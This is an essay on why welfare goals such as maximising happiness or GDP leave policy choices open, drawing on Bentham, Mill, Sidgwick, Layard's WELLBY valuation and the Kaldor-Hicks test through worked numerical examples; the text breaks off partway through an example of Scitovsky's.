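# Why a goal such as maximising happiness does not settle what a correct society is

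## What would have to be fixed for a goal to settle politics

Philosophers and economists have long asked whether a government should aim at one thing above all others, usually the happiness of its people or the output of its economy. A welfare target is a quantity that a government is supposed to make as large as possible. Such a target appeals partly because it seems to remove disagreement from politics. Once everybody accepts it, economists and statisticians only have to find out which laws and budgets raise it.

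Isaiah Berlin, a historian of ideas at Oxford, made this point in a 1958 lecture, printed as *Two Concepts of Liberty*: "Where ends are agreed, the only questions left are those of means" (Berlin, 1969). He added that questions of means are technical and not political, so experts or machines could settle them, much as engineers or doctors settle their arguments. He found the same idea in the French socialist Saint-Simon, who hoped that the administration of things would replace the government of persons, and in the Marxist prophecy that the state would wither away.

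The sentence is a conditional, and Berlin denied that its condition could ever hold. He was a value pluralist, meaning he thought that there are several ultimate values, which can conflict and do not reduce to one. But suppose that a whole country sincerely agrees to maximise happiness. Have its citizens agreed on an end in the sense that the conditional requires?

To check whether a political disagreement is about means, we can imagine that every citizen has the same complete and correct forecast of what each policy would do. If they could still disagree about which policy is best, their disagreement is not about means.

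Some philosophers doubt the conditional. Berlin considered the objection that even saintly anarchists, who have no conflicts about ultimate purposes, might face constitutional problems, and dismissed it as a mistake. Jeremy Waldron, who later held the same Oxford chair, was less sure that institutions can be set aside so quickly. In his summary of his inaugural lecture, in the University of Oxford's *Professor Jeremy Waldron delivers the inaugural Chichele Lecture*, he called it one-sided to treat political philosophy as the study of ends. He argued that democracy, representation and the rule of law also raise questions of value, including questions about people's dignity. A defender of the conditional can reply that if citizens value having a vote for its own sake, then voting is one of their ends, and they have not agreed on their ends until they have agreed about that. The reply works,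 but it makes the condition much harder to meet, because citizens must now agree on everything that anybody values for itself, including how the country makes its decisions.

### Three policies and one set of facts

An imaginary country has three equally large groups, and its government can choose between three policies. The first three columns below give each group's life satisfaction, which is people's own rating of their lives as a whole from 0 to 10. The last column gives economic output in arbitrary units.

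| Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Total satisfaction | Worst-off group | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 9 | 3 | 21 | 3 | 120 |
| Y | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 6 | 100 |
| Z | 8 | 7 | 5 | 20 | 5 | 130 |

A government chooses X if it wants the highest total satisfaction, Y if it wants the worst-off group to do as well as possible, and Z if it wants the most output. Nobody disputes the numbers, so another survey or a better economic model would not help decide between the three options.

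The government that chooses Z describes its goal as output, not happiness. The governments that choose X and Y could both honestly say that they are pursuing the happiness of the people. So could a government that multiplied the three scores instead of adding them, which is one way of giving extra weight to low scores. It would get 243 for X, 216 for Y and 280 for Z, and would choose Z. A government could therefore choose any of the three policies in the name of happiness.

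The word "happiness" alone does rule out some policies. A fourth policy that left the groups at 5, 5 and 3 would score worse than Y on all three ways of scoring happiness, because every group is worse off under it. The three can disagree when one group gains and another loses, as happens in most of politics.

### What "maximise happiness" leaves blank

The most obvious thing to fix is what happiness is. Hedonism holds that a person's welfare (how well a life goes for the person who lives it) consists only in pleasure and the absence of pain, while the preference-satisfaction account holds that it consists in getting what one wants. In *What is the general Welfare?*, the economist Manski (2025) points out that the economic concept of utility does not limit what people may want, and that some want a more equal society while others want certain inequalities to grow. Suppose that the members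 of groups 1 and 2 in the example would rather live in a more equal country, although inequality makes their lives no less pleasant. A planner who adds up pleasures can ignore that wish, but one who adds up satisfied preferences has to count it and may end up preferring Z to X.

A goal must also specify *how to measure* satisfaction. The total of 21 for X makes sense only if the ratings are cardinal, meaning that they give the size of the gaps between levels of satisfaction as well as their order. If the ratings are ordinal, they give only the order, and any relabelling that keeps the order is as good as the original. For example, replacing the ratings 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 with 0, 1, 10, 11, 12 and 13 keeps the order but changes the totals to 26 for X, 30 for Y and 24 for Z, which moves Y from last place to first. The government that looks only to the worst-off group is unaffected, since it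 needs to know only which group is lowest. But both governments rely on interpersonal comparison, the judgement that one person is better off, or gains more, than another. If a 6 from group 1 and a 6 from group 3 describe quite different states of mind, neither the total nor the search for the worst-off group means very much.

*Whose happiness counts* matters at least as much. If group 3 consists of foreign workers and only citizens count, X has the highest total by a wider margin than before, 18 against 15 for Z and 12 for Y. The government that looks to the worst-off also prefers X, because the lowest score among citizens is 9 under X, 7 under Z and 6 under Y. Excluding group 3 ends the dispute between those two governments, at that group's expense. Manski notes that people may also differ over whether to include past and future generations and other forms of life. If a policy changes how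 many people there will be, someone also has to choose between the total and the average. Under X, adding a fourth group of the same size with a satisfaction of 4 would raise the total from 21 to 25 but lower the average from 7 to 6.25.

The next blank, as the table has shown, is *how to combine* the welfare of different people into one ranking. Economists and philosophers call this aggregation. A rule for doing it, called a social welfare function, takes everyone's welfare or preferences and ranks the options for society. Adding everyone's welfare is one such rule, though a contested one. Another ranks options by the welfare of the worst-off, but it is incomplete. X and the fourth policy above both leave the worst-off group at 3, so the rule needs a way to break ties. In *Equality of What?*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1979) describes one, which he calls leximin. If the worst-off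 people in two societies are equally well off, one compares the second worst-off, then the third worst-off, and so on.

The last thing to fix is the *period* over which happiness is counted. Suppose the table describes only the first year, and from the second year onwards groups 1 and 2 get used to policy X and drop from 9 to 8, while the scores under Z stay the same. Over one year, X leads Z by 21 to 20. Over two years, they tie at 40. Over three years, Z leads by 60 to 59, and its lead grows every year after that. Even if everyone agrees on the forecast, the choice between X and Z depends on how far ahead the government chooses to look.

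### Utilitarianism as three separate claims

Somebody might answer that philosophers filled in most of these blanks long ago, and that the result is utilitarianism, the view that the right act or policy is the one that produces the greatest total welfare. It is true that utilitarianism is much more definite than the slogan. But it gets there by joining several claims which a person can accept or reject one at a time. Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, the introduction to a volume of essays by philosophers and economists, take it apart as follows:

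- **Consequentialism:** choose actions, rules and institutions by the states of affairs that result from them.
- **Welfarism:** judge states of affairs only by the welfare of the people in them.
- **Sum-ranking:** judge the welfare of many people only by adding it up.

Sen and Williams focus on how much information a utilitarian discards. A full description of three groups of people under policy X would include their work, their families, their laws and their promises to one another. A welfarist reduces this to three welfare scores, 9, 9 and 3. Sum-ranking turns these into a total of 21, which is also the total for 7, 7 and 7, so the total alone doesn't show how welfare is distributed. A consequentialist then judges every law and action by its effect on that total. Sen and Williams remark that people count as individuals in this calculation no more than petrol tanks do in an analysis of national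 petrol consumption.

The government that chose Y rejects sum-ranking but may keep the rest of utilitarianism. Sen describes welfarism as less demanding than utilitarianism because it leaves open which function of people's welfare to use.

A case from Sen and Williams illustrates what rejecting welfarism would involve. Mr A does not want to read a certain book, but he wants even more strongly that Ms B should not read it. If only the strength of desires matters, his wish about her reading weighs more than his wish about his own. Many people would say that it should weigh less, since he has a right to decide what he reads but not what she reads. A strict welfarist cannot use that difference, except where it affects somebody's welfare. Similarly, if groups 1 and 2 owe part of their 9s under policy X to a law that bans group 3's newspapers, the ban counts against X only through its effect on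 the scores.

If the government that chose Z values output for its own sake, it is not welfarist. If it uses output as a rough measure of welfare, it is still welfarist, but it is making the factual assumption that more output means more welfare. The table shows that this is a poor assumption for both total welfare and the welfare of the worst-off group.

Consequentialism can be disputed separately from welfare and its distribution. Suppose the government can introduce X only by breaking a pension promise to group 3. A critic might accept that X leads to the best state of affairs, even counting the broken promise, and still hold that a government must not break its word. Conversely, Sen criticises utilitarianism in *Utilitarianism and Welfarism* without disputing consequentialism.

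Sen and Williams argue that anyone who uses utilitarianism as a standard for public action must also assume a supreme body that chooses for society as a whole. A state can exist without such a body, and whether it should have one is already a political question. Some utilitarians reply that their own standard may favour spreading decisions among many people. Even if it does, the case for spreading power would then rest on a calculation of welfare, and citizens who think they are entitled to a share of power whatever the result will not accept that as the reason.

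### Contestable goals and unspecified goals

Critics of welfare targets often conflate two complaints. The first is that the goal is contestable, because people can reasonably disagree about the philosophical question of whether happiness is the purpose of a society. The second is that the goal is underspecified, so even people who accept it would have to say more before they could rank one society above another.

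A goal can be widely disputed with almost no vagueness, or very vague with almost no dispute. For example, a ministry could be told to maximise the sum of the yearly answers that adult residents give to the 0 to 10 life-satisfaction question over the next twenty years, counting every point and every year equally. Given forecasts of those answers under each policy, a computer could rank the policies. Yet many people would reject the instruction because it leaves out children, ignores everything after the twenty years and gives no weight to rights.

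The phrase "general Welfare" appears twice in the US Constitution. Hardly anyone is against the general welfare, but Manski writes that the phrase has rhetorical appeal "but it lacks substance". The Constitution does not define it, and according to Manski neither Congress nor the Supreme Court has made its meaning clear since.

He finds the same fault in how people talk about equity, and gives a medical example. Suppose, to put numbers on it, that a drug cures 80 per cent of the patients who take it in one group and 40 per cent in another, and nobody recovers without it. If doctors treat everyone, the groups get equal treatment but unequal cure rates. To make the cure rates equal while still treating everyone in the second group, doctors would have to treat only half of the first. Two health ministers who both campaigned for equity could therefore give opposite orders.

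Manski's remedy is for economists to write out their social welfare functions in full. He expects this to reduce confusion but not to end disagreement, which seems right. It leaves open who should choose the values in them. The economist Paul Samuelson thought society should supply the values and economists should work out what follows. In practice, Manski says, society supplies values too vague to use, so economists have to guess. He describes the functions in his own research as based on some mixture of conjecture about society's values, evidence about what people prefer, and mathematical convenience, and he worries that the functions economists commonly study are far from what people want. If voters leave the goal vague, an analyst will probably specify it, perhaps choosing a version only because it makes the mathematics easier.

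Some unspecified details hardly matter philosophically, such as whether a survey goes out in March or September. But the meaning of "happiness" doesn't determine whether a government should prefer happiness scores of 9, 9 and 3 for three groups to scores of 6, 6 and 6, or whether the foreign workers in group 3 count. Other people can reasonably reject any answer to these questions, so each answer that makes the goal more precise also gives its defenders more to justify. If a member of group 3 voted for happiness and then learns that the ministry looks only at the total, she can fairly say that she never agreed to that way of measuring it.

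## The case for making happiness the goal of government

The member of group 3 never agreed to a ministry that looks only at total happiness, but a utilitarian can reply that the ministry counted her happiness as much as everyone else's, and that few governments in history have offered foreign workers that much. Utilitarians think that laws matter because of how they affect people's lives, and that nobody's life matters less because of who they are.

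### Bentham's test for laws

The English philosopher and legal reformer Jeremy Bentham built a theory of law on the idea that government should aim at happiness. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he defines the principle of utility as the one that approves or disapproves of every action, including "every measure of government", according to whether it tends to increase or reduce the happiness of those whose interest is in question. He argues that a community is a fictitious body made up of its members, so its interest can only be the sum of theirs. If a minister says that a war serves the nation, we can ask which people it will make happier, and by how much. Bentham's follower John Stuart Mill later credited him with the dictum that everybody should count for one and nobody for more than one.

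Bentham was a hedonist, and in the fourth chapter of the *Introduction* he explains how to measure pleasure and pain. For one person, the value of a pleasure or pain depends on its intensity, its duration, how certain it is and how soon it will come. An act that causes a pleasure is better if more pleasures are likely to follow (fecundity) and pains are unlikely to (purity). The seventh factor is extent, the number of people the act affects. A legislator adds up the pleasures and subtracts the pains for each person affected, then adds up the results.

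Suppose a council is thinking of closing a street to lorries at night. Better sleep would give each of 900 residents 2 units of pleasure, and the closure would take 10 units from each of 100 drivers. The residents would gain 1,800 units and the drivers would lose 1,000, so the council should close the street. If there is only an even chance that the closure will make the street quieter, the residents' expected gain falls to 900 and the council should leave the street open. But if a good night's sleep would also make each resident's next day better by 1 unit, their expected gain rises to 1,350 and the council should close the street after all. Bentham thought legislators should keep this procedure in view, and that they would judge more exactly the closer they came to it, but he did not expect anyone to go through it before every decision.

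He used the test mainly to criticise the criminal law of his day. In a later chapter, *Cases Unmeet for Punishment*, he starts by claiming that all punishment is an evil in itself, because it hurts somebody, so a legislator may use it only to prevent a greater evil. That rules out punishment where the act does no harm on balance, where punishment could not prevent the act, where it would cause more suffering than it prevents, and where something less harmful would work as well. A law that parliament passes after the act, for instance, cannot have deterred anybody. And when somebody publishes harmful opinions, Bentham recommends a written reply over punishment, since a good reply can keep readers from adopting them and causes less suffering than a prison sentence.

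Courts in parts of Europe had executed people by burning them or breaking them on the wheel. Bentham objects to these punishments in *The Rationale of Punishment*, a book that editors compiled from his manuscripts. He argues that the worst thing about these deaths is how long they last, but people who hear of a punishment are struck by its intensity and hardly take in its duration, so most of the extra agony deters nobody. The philosopher Hugo Adam Bedau has traced how Bentham later argued against the death penalty in general, also on utilitarian grounds, and returned to the subject near the end of his life in an essay addressed to the citizens of France.

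English law also hanged men for sodomy. Bentham argued for decriminalising it in an essay written in about 1785 and first published in 1978 as *Offences Against One's Self*. He considered the harms that people alleged, such as weakening men or threatening marriage and population, and argued that sodomy caused none of them. Judging the law by its effect on happiness is attractive here because anyone who wants to keep the law has to say whom the act hurts.

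However, the protection depends on how everyone's feelings add up. A strict hedonist has to count the distress of disgusted neighbours too. Bentham even counted the pleasure that victims take in seeing an offender suffer. He held that this pleasure could never equal the offender's pain and so could not justify punishment by itself, but that is a claim about how much people feel, and he had no measurements to support it.

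Alexander Wedderburn, a law officer of the Crown who later became Lord Chancellor, reportedly called the principle of utility dangerous. Bentham agreed in a note of 1822, saying it was dangerous to any government whose real aim was the happiness of one ruler and a few friends. He added that it also threatened Wedderburn's own interests, since as Chancellor he had £25,000 a year and 500 church sinecures to hand out.

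### Mill's proof

None of this gives people who don't already care about total happiness a reason to start. Bentham thought that no direct proof was possible, because a chain of proofs has to begin somewhere. Mill agreed that ultimate ends do not admit of proof in the ordinary sense, but in *Utilitarianism* (1861) he offered an argument that he thought should persuade a reasonable person. Philosophers usually call it his proof. It runs roughly as follows:

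1. The only evidence that an object is visible is that people see it. Likewise, the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it.
2. Each person desires his or her own happiness, so each person's happiness is a good to that person.
3. The general happiness is therefore a good to all persons taken together.
4. People desire nothing else for its own sake, except as a part of their happiness. Happiness is therefore the only thing desirable as an end.

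The standard objection to the first step is that "visible" means able to be seen, whereas "desirable" means worth desiring. People desire revenge and a twentieth cigarette, but this does not show that they should. Mill's defenders reply that he was talking about evidence, not meaning. How things look is our only evidence of their colour, although looks sometimes mislead us. Similarly, what people want after experience and reflection may be evidence of what is worth wanting. A defender might add that Mill's wording allows this reading, since he uses the word "evidence" himself.

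The reply defends the first step but makes the argument depend more on the fourth. If desire is evidence of value, then people's desires for knowledge, fame or virtue are evidence that those are valuable too. Mill answers that someone who has come to love virtue for itself has made it part of his happiness. But if anything people want for itself becomes part of their happiness, "happiness" no longer means only pleasure, and the goal has shifted partly towards satisfying preferences.

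The other standard objection concerns the third step. The fact that my happiness is good for me and yours is good for you gives neither of us a reason to pursue the sum, just as the fact that every bidder at an auction wants to win does not imply that anybody wants all the bidders to win. Mill explained in a letter of 1868 that he had meant only that if A's happiness is a good, and B's, and C's, then the sum of these goods must be a good. He had not meant that everybody's happiness is a good to everybody else. This more modest claim still assumes that what is good for A is also good from a neutral point of view, and that such goods add up.

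Even if we grant both assumptions, A may ask why she should give up her own happiness for a larger sum. Her question is a serious problem for a theory of how to live, but a smaller one for a theory of government, because a legislature is supposed to act for A, B and C together and has no happiness of its own to give up, though its members do.

### Moore's open question

The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore attacked Mill's first step in *Principia Ethica* (1903), and his best-known argument there applies to anyone who defines "good" as "pleasant". If the two words meant the same, then "this is pleasant, but is it good?" would be as silly a question as "this is pleasant, but is it pleasant?" But someone who understands both words can still wonder whether the pleasure of a cruel joke is good. Moore concluded that "good" does not mean "pleasant", and he thought the same argument ruled out any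 other definition of "good" in terms of natural facts.

Bentham is vulnerable to this argument. He writes that words such as "ought" and "right" have meaning only when we interpret them by the principle of utility. If that is a definition, then "it is right to increase happiness" means only that what increases happiness increases happiness, which gives a government no reason to increase happiness.

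Some philosophers reply that a correct definition can be surprising. A mathematics student may understand two expressions yet need a long proof to see that they are equivalent, so a question can feel open even when meaning alone fixes its answer. Others reply that two words with different meanings can pick out the same property. People who knew what "water" meant could still sensibly ask whether water was H2O, and perhaps goodness is pleasure in the same way. Chemists could settle their question by experiment, but it is much less clear what would settle whether goodness is pleasure.

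A utilitarian can also give up the definition. Moore distinguished what "good" means from which things are good, and his argument concerns only the meaning. Pleasure could still be the only thing good in itself, even if "good" does not mean "pleasure". Moore did not believe this, since he also valued beauty and friendship, but he needed other arguments against it.

### Sidgwick's axioms

Henry Sidgwick, who taught Moore, had already taken this route. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) he treated "good" and "ought" as ideas that we cannot define in terms of pleasure or desire, and he looked for principles that a careful person could see to be true without deriving them from anything else. Three matter most here:

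- **Justice:** if an action is right for me, it is right for anyone whose nature and circumstances are relevantly similar. That I am I and you are you makes no difference by itself.
- **Prudence:** a later moment of my life matters as much as an earlier one. I may discount next year's pleasure because it is less certain, but not merely because it is later.
- **Benevolence:** one person's good is no more important than another's from what Sidgwick called the point of view of the universe, and a rational being should aim at good generally.

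Happiness does not appear in any of Sidgwick's three axioms. He argued separately that when we reflect on what makes knowledge, virtue or beauty worth having, we find nothing of ultimate value except desirable states of consciousness, by which he meant pleasure. Someone can therefore accept all three axioms and still reject happiness as the goal.

Sidgwick rested his case on axioms, and so conceded that the goal is a philosophical commitment which no survey or experiment could establish. But he denied that this made it arbitrary. A principle that seems self-evident may be only a habit or a prejudice, so a principle, unlike a taste for strawberries, has to meet four conditions before it can be trusted: its terms must be clear, it must still seem evident after careful reflection, it must be consistent with other principles that seem equally evident, and competent judges must not disagree about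 it.

Sidgwick has trouble meeting the last condition, because able philosophers disagree about whether pleasure is the only good. He has more trouble with the third. He found it just as evident that a person may reasonably put his own happiness first, and he admitted at the end of the book that he could not reconcile this with benevolence unless something like a just God made the two coincide. His axioms also don't fully settle how happiness should be distributed. The government that chose policy Y for the sake of the worst-off group could say that it too regards everyone's good as equally important, and that this is why it refuses to give one group a 9 when that means a 3 for another.

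### Goodin on public officials

Sidgwick's conflict arises for a private person deciding how to live. In *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy* (1995), Robert Goodin argues that philosophers have spent a century defending utilitarianism where it is weakest, as a guide to personal conduct. He accepts much of the criticism of it in that role. Someone who calculated the consequences of every kind gesture would be a cold friend and would have no time left to act on the results.

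Goodin thinks the same traits are virtues in a public official. We expect parents to favour their own children, but a housing officer who puts her son at the top of the waiting list is corrupt. We like a friend to act from the heart, but ministers should find out what a policy will do before they adopt it. Goodin borrows an example from the philosopher R. M. Hare, who thought the worst thing about the British and French attack at Suez in 1956 was how unthinkingly the two governments acted. Goodin also argues that officials sometimes have to do things for a greater public good that would be wrong for a private person, and that an official who follows sacred rules whatever happens is irresponsible.

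Officials also know less about the individuals they affect than friends and parents do. A minister who sets the school starting age for a whole country cannot know every child and has to go by what usually happens. She can choose only a general rule, so a theory that compares rules by their overall effects suits her position well. She can also explain and defend the rule in public, so it need not involve the secrecy that critics of utilitarian rulers fear.

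Goodin makes a good case that officials should be impartial and pay attention to consequences. It is less clear that this justifies seeking the greatest total utility. An official who cares most about the worst-off is just as impartial, and can use the same averages. Goodin also does not want officials to maximise happiness as Bentham understood it. He says pleasures and preferences vary so much that they would overwhelm policymakers, who should instead promote people's basic interests, meaning resources and capabilities useful to almost anyone. If he is right, the situation of officials is a reason to prefer a utilitarian government, but also a reason not to give it a happiness target.

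### Layard's programme and the WELLBY

The economist Richard Layard thinks governments can now aim at happiness directly. In *Happiness* (2005), he justifies the goal much as Sidgwick might have. We can say that health or money matters because it makes people happier, but we can give no further reason why happiness matters, and Layard thinks we need none. He adds survey data to Bentham's argument. The surveys ask large numbers of people how they feel and how satisfied they are with their lives, and economists use the answers to estimate how unemployment, illness or loneliness affects them. Layard concluded that governments were neglecting mental illness. He and the psychologist David Clark campaigned for the National Health Service to offer talking therapies on a large scale, which it began to do in England in 2008.

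The programme needs a common unit to compare a therapy service with a bus route, and the WELLBY provides one. A WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction on a 0 to 10 scale, for one person, for one year. According to the OECD's *The WELLBY Well-being Valuation Method in the United Kingdom* (2025), academics at the London School of Economics, where Layard works, developed the method. An analyst estimates how many WELLBYs a policy would add, then multiplies that number by a standard price.

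Suppose a council spends £5 million on a service for lonely people, and 1,000 people gain 0.5 points of life satisfaction for two years:

1,000 people × 0.5 points × 2 years = 1,000 WELLBYs

£5,000,000 ÷ 1,000 WELLBYs = £5,000 per WELLBY

HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) values a WELLBY at £13,000, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000, in 2019 prices. This is still the official figure. *The Green Book (2026)*, the UK government's main manual for assessing public spending, refers analysts to the wellbeing guidance for the latest value. The Chancellor announced no new figure when an MP asked in June 2026 whether she would update that guidance (Hansard, *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance*, 2026).

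If the £5 million is also in 2019 prices, each WELLBY costs the council £5,000, and the Treasury values it at £13,000. The benefits come to £13 million, or £2.60 for every pound spent, and even the low value gives £2. For a later year, the analyst has to multiply the £13,000 by the ratio of that year's prices to 2019 prices, and by the same ratio for real national income per head, raised to the power 1.3. If prices had risen by 25 per cent since 2019 and real income per head by 2 per cent, a WELLBY would be worth about £16,700.

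A full appraisal would also discount the second year by 1.5 per cent, which leaves about 993 WELLBYs and raises the cost of each to about £5,040. Sidgwick would have accepted a discount for the risk that the benefits never arrive, but not for the delay itself.

The price of £13,000 is the midpoint of two estimates. For the lower one, the Treasury starts with its value for a year of life in full health, £70,158. People without health problems rate their lives at about 8, and the guidance assumes that a life rated 1 is no better than death, so a healthy year is worth 7 points and each point is worth £10,023. The guidance mentions a small survey that put the rating equivalent to death nearer 2. At 2, a point would be worth £11,693.

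The higher estimate comes from the relationship between income and life satisfaction. In the study that the Treasury uses, satisfaction rises by 1.96 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of income. For someone on average earnings of £30,673, a small pay rise therefore increases satisfaction at a rate of one point per £15,649 (£30,673 ÷ 1.96). The Treasury describes both figures as estimates of willingness to pay, so even this official measure of happiness relies on how much money people would give up for it. But the Treasury tells analysts to use the same value for rich and poor, on grounds of equity. A point of satisfaction therefore counts as much for a cleaner as for a banker, as Bentham's rule requires.

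A government can rank policies by their cost per WELLBY. According to an estimate in the Treasury guidance, unemployment lowers life satisfaction by 0.46 points, beyond the effect of the lost wages. If another £5 million would keep 800 people in work for two years, it would buy 736 WELLBYs at about £6,800 each. The service for lonely people costs less per WELLBY, though counting the wages people keep might reverse the order. The ranking also depends on whether the service causes the half-point gain. According to the guidance, the causal evidence on loneliness is unclear, and critics also doubt the 0 to 10 scale.

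British officials can do all this without making happiness the goal of government. The UK government states that ministers, not the *Green Book*, choose objectives, and that the ratio of benefits to costs is not the only basis for selecting projects. Layard and three other economists went further in a 2020 article, *A Happy Choice*, which argued for wellbeing as the goal of government. In December 2026 the World Wellbeing Movement, a charity with similar aims, published *Wellbeing and the 10 Year Plan*, which asked the government for a national wellbeing framework, a yearly wellbeing statement to Parliament and a senior minister responsible for happiness.

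### What the critic would use instead

Critics may object that nobody has proved happiness is the right goal. Utilitarians can reply that governments still have to make choices, and that the other ways of making them lack such a proof too. A health minister who refuses to compare hip operations with treatment for depression still signs a budget that funds more of one and less of the other. A constitution that puts rights above happiness assumes that rights matter more, and leaving everything to people's own choices assumes that those choices deserve respect even when they make people miserable.

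Bentham asks critics of the happiness principle whether they judge by any principle, and whether that principle is more than a name for their own feelings. If it is only a feeling, then either it binds everyone else, which he calls despotic, or each person may follow his own, which he calls anarchic, since two people who can say only "I like this" and "I don't like it" have nothing left to discuss. The happiness principle at least gives them something outside their own reactions to argue about, namely how a law affects people.

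Bentham goes too far when he adds that anyone who argues against utility is unknowingly relying on it. Suppose a sheriff could prevent a deadly riot by hanging an innocent man. Someone who objects that the man has done nothing to deserve it may stand by that reason even if the riot would cause more suffering. The reason is not about total happiness, and it is more than a report of a feeling, because it applies to every innocent person, including those the objector dislikes.

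The utilitarian's answer works well against critics who call happiness an arbitrary goal while taking their own values for granted, but not against a critic who admits to having a commitment too. She and the utilitarian then have to argue about which commitment is better, and they cannot settle that by forecasting WELLBYs.

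## The case for economic output and willingness to pay

A government that aims at happiness has to defend a view of what happiness is. Many governments and economists prefer a goal stated in money, partly because it seems to spare them that argument. Statisticians can count what a country produces without deciding what makes a life go well, and they can check their figures against invoices and tax returns. Income is also useful to people with very different aims. One person may spend a pay rise on a pilgrimage and another on a motorbike, and the state does not have to decide who chose better.

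The usual measure of output is gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. According to the headline figures in HM Treasury's annual report (2026), GDP per person grew by 0.8 per cent in 2025–26, but real household disposable income per person fell by 0.3 per cent. A country can therefore produce more per person while its households have less to spend.

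Economists who advise on particular policies usually add up willingness to pay instead, which is the most money each person would give up to get a policy or avoid it. This measure can include things that nobody sells. Suppose a free park costs £2 million a year to run, and the residents would together pay £5 million a year to keep it. Statisticians count the park in GDP at roughly its cost, £2 million. An economist using willingness to pay would calculate a net benefit of £3 million.

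### What GDP leaves out

Statisticians can calculate GDP by adding up spending:

GDP = household consumption + investment + government purchases + exports − imports

GDP leaves out most unpaid work. If two parents each look after their own children, that care adds nothing to GDP. If they look after each other's children instead, and each pays the other £20,000 a year, GDP rises by £40,000, although the children get no more care than before.

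In *Countries Need to Look Beyond GDP*, two former heads of government, Jakobsdóttir and Sturgeon (2026), complain that GDP rises when a forest is felled or workers clean up an oil spill, but not when somebody looks after an elderly parent. They support a UN expert group's proposal for a dashboard of 31 indicators alongside GDP. Cleaning up a spill is worthwhile, but statisticians add the cost of the cleanup to GDP without subtracting the damage.

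Simon Kuznets, the economist who produced the first official American estimates of national income, warned against using them to judge welfare. Senator Robert La Follette asked for the estimates in 1932 because he thought federal spending could help end the Great Depression, and the government knew too little about the economy to direct it, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (2020). Kuznets ran the study and was responsible for the text of its report, the US Department of Commerce's *National Income, 1929-32* (1934). He told Congress that a nation's welfare can "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income", because the total does not show how income is distributed and takes no account of how hard or unpleasant the work was. The Center for Global Development's *Beyond GDP* repeats his warning more than ninety years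 later. In other passages, quoted in PRIME's *Origins of National Income*, Kuznets rejects the inference that a 30 per cent fall in national income means a 30 per cent fall in welfare, or that a country with twice the income of another is twice as well off.

Statisticians also have to choose what to count as output. Kuznets left out illegal trade such as bootlegging, but British statisticians have included estimates for illegal drugs and prostitution since 2014. *The Impolitic Wisdom of Simon Kuznets* quotes the economist Diane Coyle on a bigger change during the Second World War. Under the older definitions, the economy seemed to shrink whenever private consumption fell, even if war production was growing, and for that reason a government agency failed to get the extra public spending it recommended in 1941. Officials then adopted a measure that treats armaments as output like any other.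 That measure suits planners who want to know how much a country can produce in a war, but it is less suitable for measuring how well people live.

### The Kaldor-Hicks test

Willingness to pay avoids several of these problems, since people would pay to have quiet streets and to keep forests standing. But a policy nearly always makes somebody worse off, so economists need a way to weigh losses against gains.

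In the 1930s, economists debated whether a policy that harms some people can be called a gain for the community. Their example was Parliament's 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, British taxes on imported grain. Repeal made bread cheaper and landowners poorer. According to the encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics*, Roy Harrod argued that economists could call this a gain for the community only if they treated the people affected as equal in some sense. Lionel Robbins doubted that economics could justify such comparisons between persons. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor replied that economists could avoid these comparisons by showing that the winners could compensate the landowners in full and still be better off.

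Hicks developed the idea in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics* (1939). He compared adding up different people's satisfactions to taking a temperature with many thermometers that work on different principles. An economist could use his own thermometer instead, but then he would be judging by his own idea of the good, like a prophet or social reformer. He could also combine the readings, but then he would have to weight each one, and Hicks saw no reason to prefer one set of weights to another. Kaldor's test, now called the Kaldor-Hicks test, seemed to avoid both problems. A policy passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still gain, whether or not they do. Feldman, in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, quotes Kaldor's view that whether to compensate the landlords was a political question, on which an economist as such could hardly give an opinion.

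Suppose a project affects two people. The first earns £100,000 a year and would pay £1,000 for it. The second earns £10,000 and would pay £600 to stop it. If £600 would also be enough to compensate the second person, the project passes a cost-benefit test, with a net benefit of £400.

Now suppose a pound matters to people in inverse proportion to their income, so it matters ten times as much to the second person. We can then divide each gain or loss by the person's income. The gain is £1,000 ÷ £100,000 = 0.01 and the loss is £600 ÷ £10,000 = 0.06, so the project fails. The table also shows what happens if the first person actually pays the second £700.

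| | Earns £100,000 | Earns £10,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pounds, no compensation | +1,000 | −600 | +400 |
| Weighted, no compensation | +0.01 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Pounds, £700 paid | +300 | +100 | +400 |
| Weighted, £700 paid | +0.003 | +0.01 | +0.013 |

If the payment happens, both people gain and the project is an improvement by either method. Without it, the result depends on the weights. The project fails if a pound matters more than 1.67 times as much to the poorer person as to the richer one (£1,000 ÷ £600), so it could fail even with less steep weights than these.

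An official who approves the project because of the £400 is weighting every pound equally, even if she says she has used no weights. If a pound matters ten times as much to the poorer person, she is counting a given amount of welfare ten times as much when it goes to the richer one. Hicks wrote that equal weights "are just one possible system of weights like the rest". He was criticising earlier economists who added up money gains, but the point applies just as well to anyone who uses his own test to recommend a project without compensation.

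Hicks did not say that compensation was always due, because he thought that was a question of distribution, on which no principle could win general acceptance. But he worried that economic progress had left enough victims to give sound policy a bad name, and he wanted economists to consider each reform alongside a way to compensate the losers. They should also count the cost of compensation, since the taxes that pay for it may reduce production. In the example, if moving the money from one person to the other cost more than £400, compensation would use up the whole gain.

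The £600 figure also depends on how the loss is measured. People with little money cannot offer much to stop a project, though they may demand a lot to accept it. If the second person would pay only £600 to stop the project but would need £1,200 in compensation to accept it, the project fails the Kaldor-Hicks test even without weights. An analyst who uses the lower figure because it is easier to estimate would wrongly pass the project.

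### A policy and its reversal can both pass

The test also has a logical problem, which the economist Tibor Scitovsky found in 1941. For example, under policy P a country has two loaves and one fish. Adam gets both loaves and Eve gets the fish. Under policy Q the country has one loaf and two fish. Adam gets the loaf and Eve gets both fish. Adam would rather have a loaf and a fish than two loaves, and Eve would rather have a loaf and a fish than two fish.

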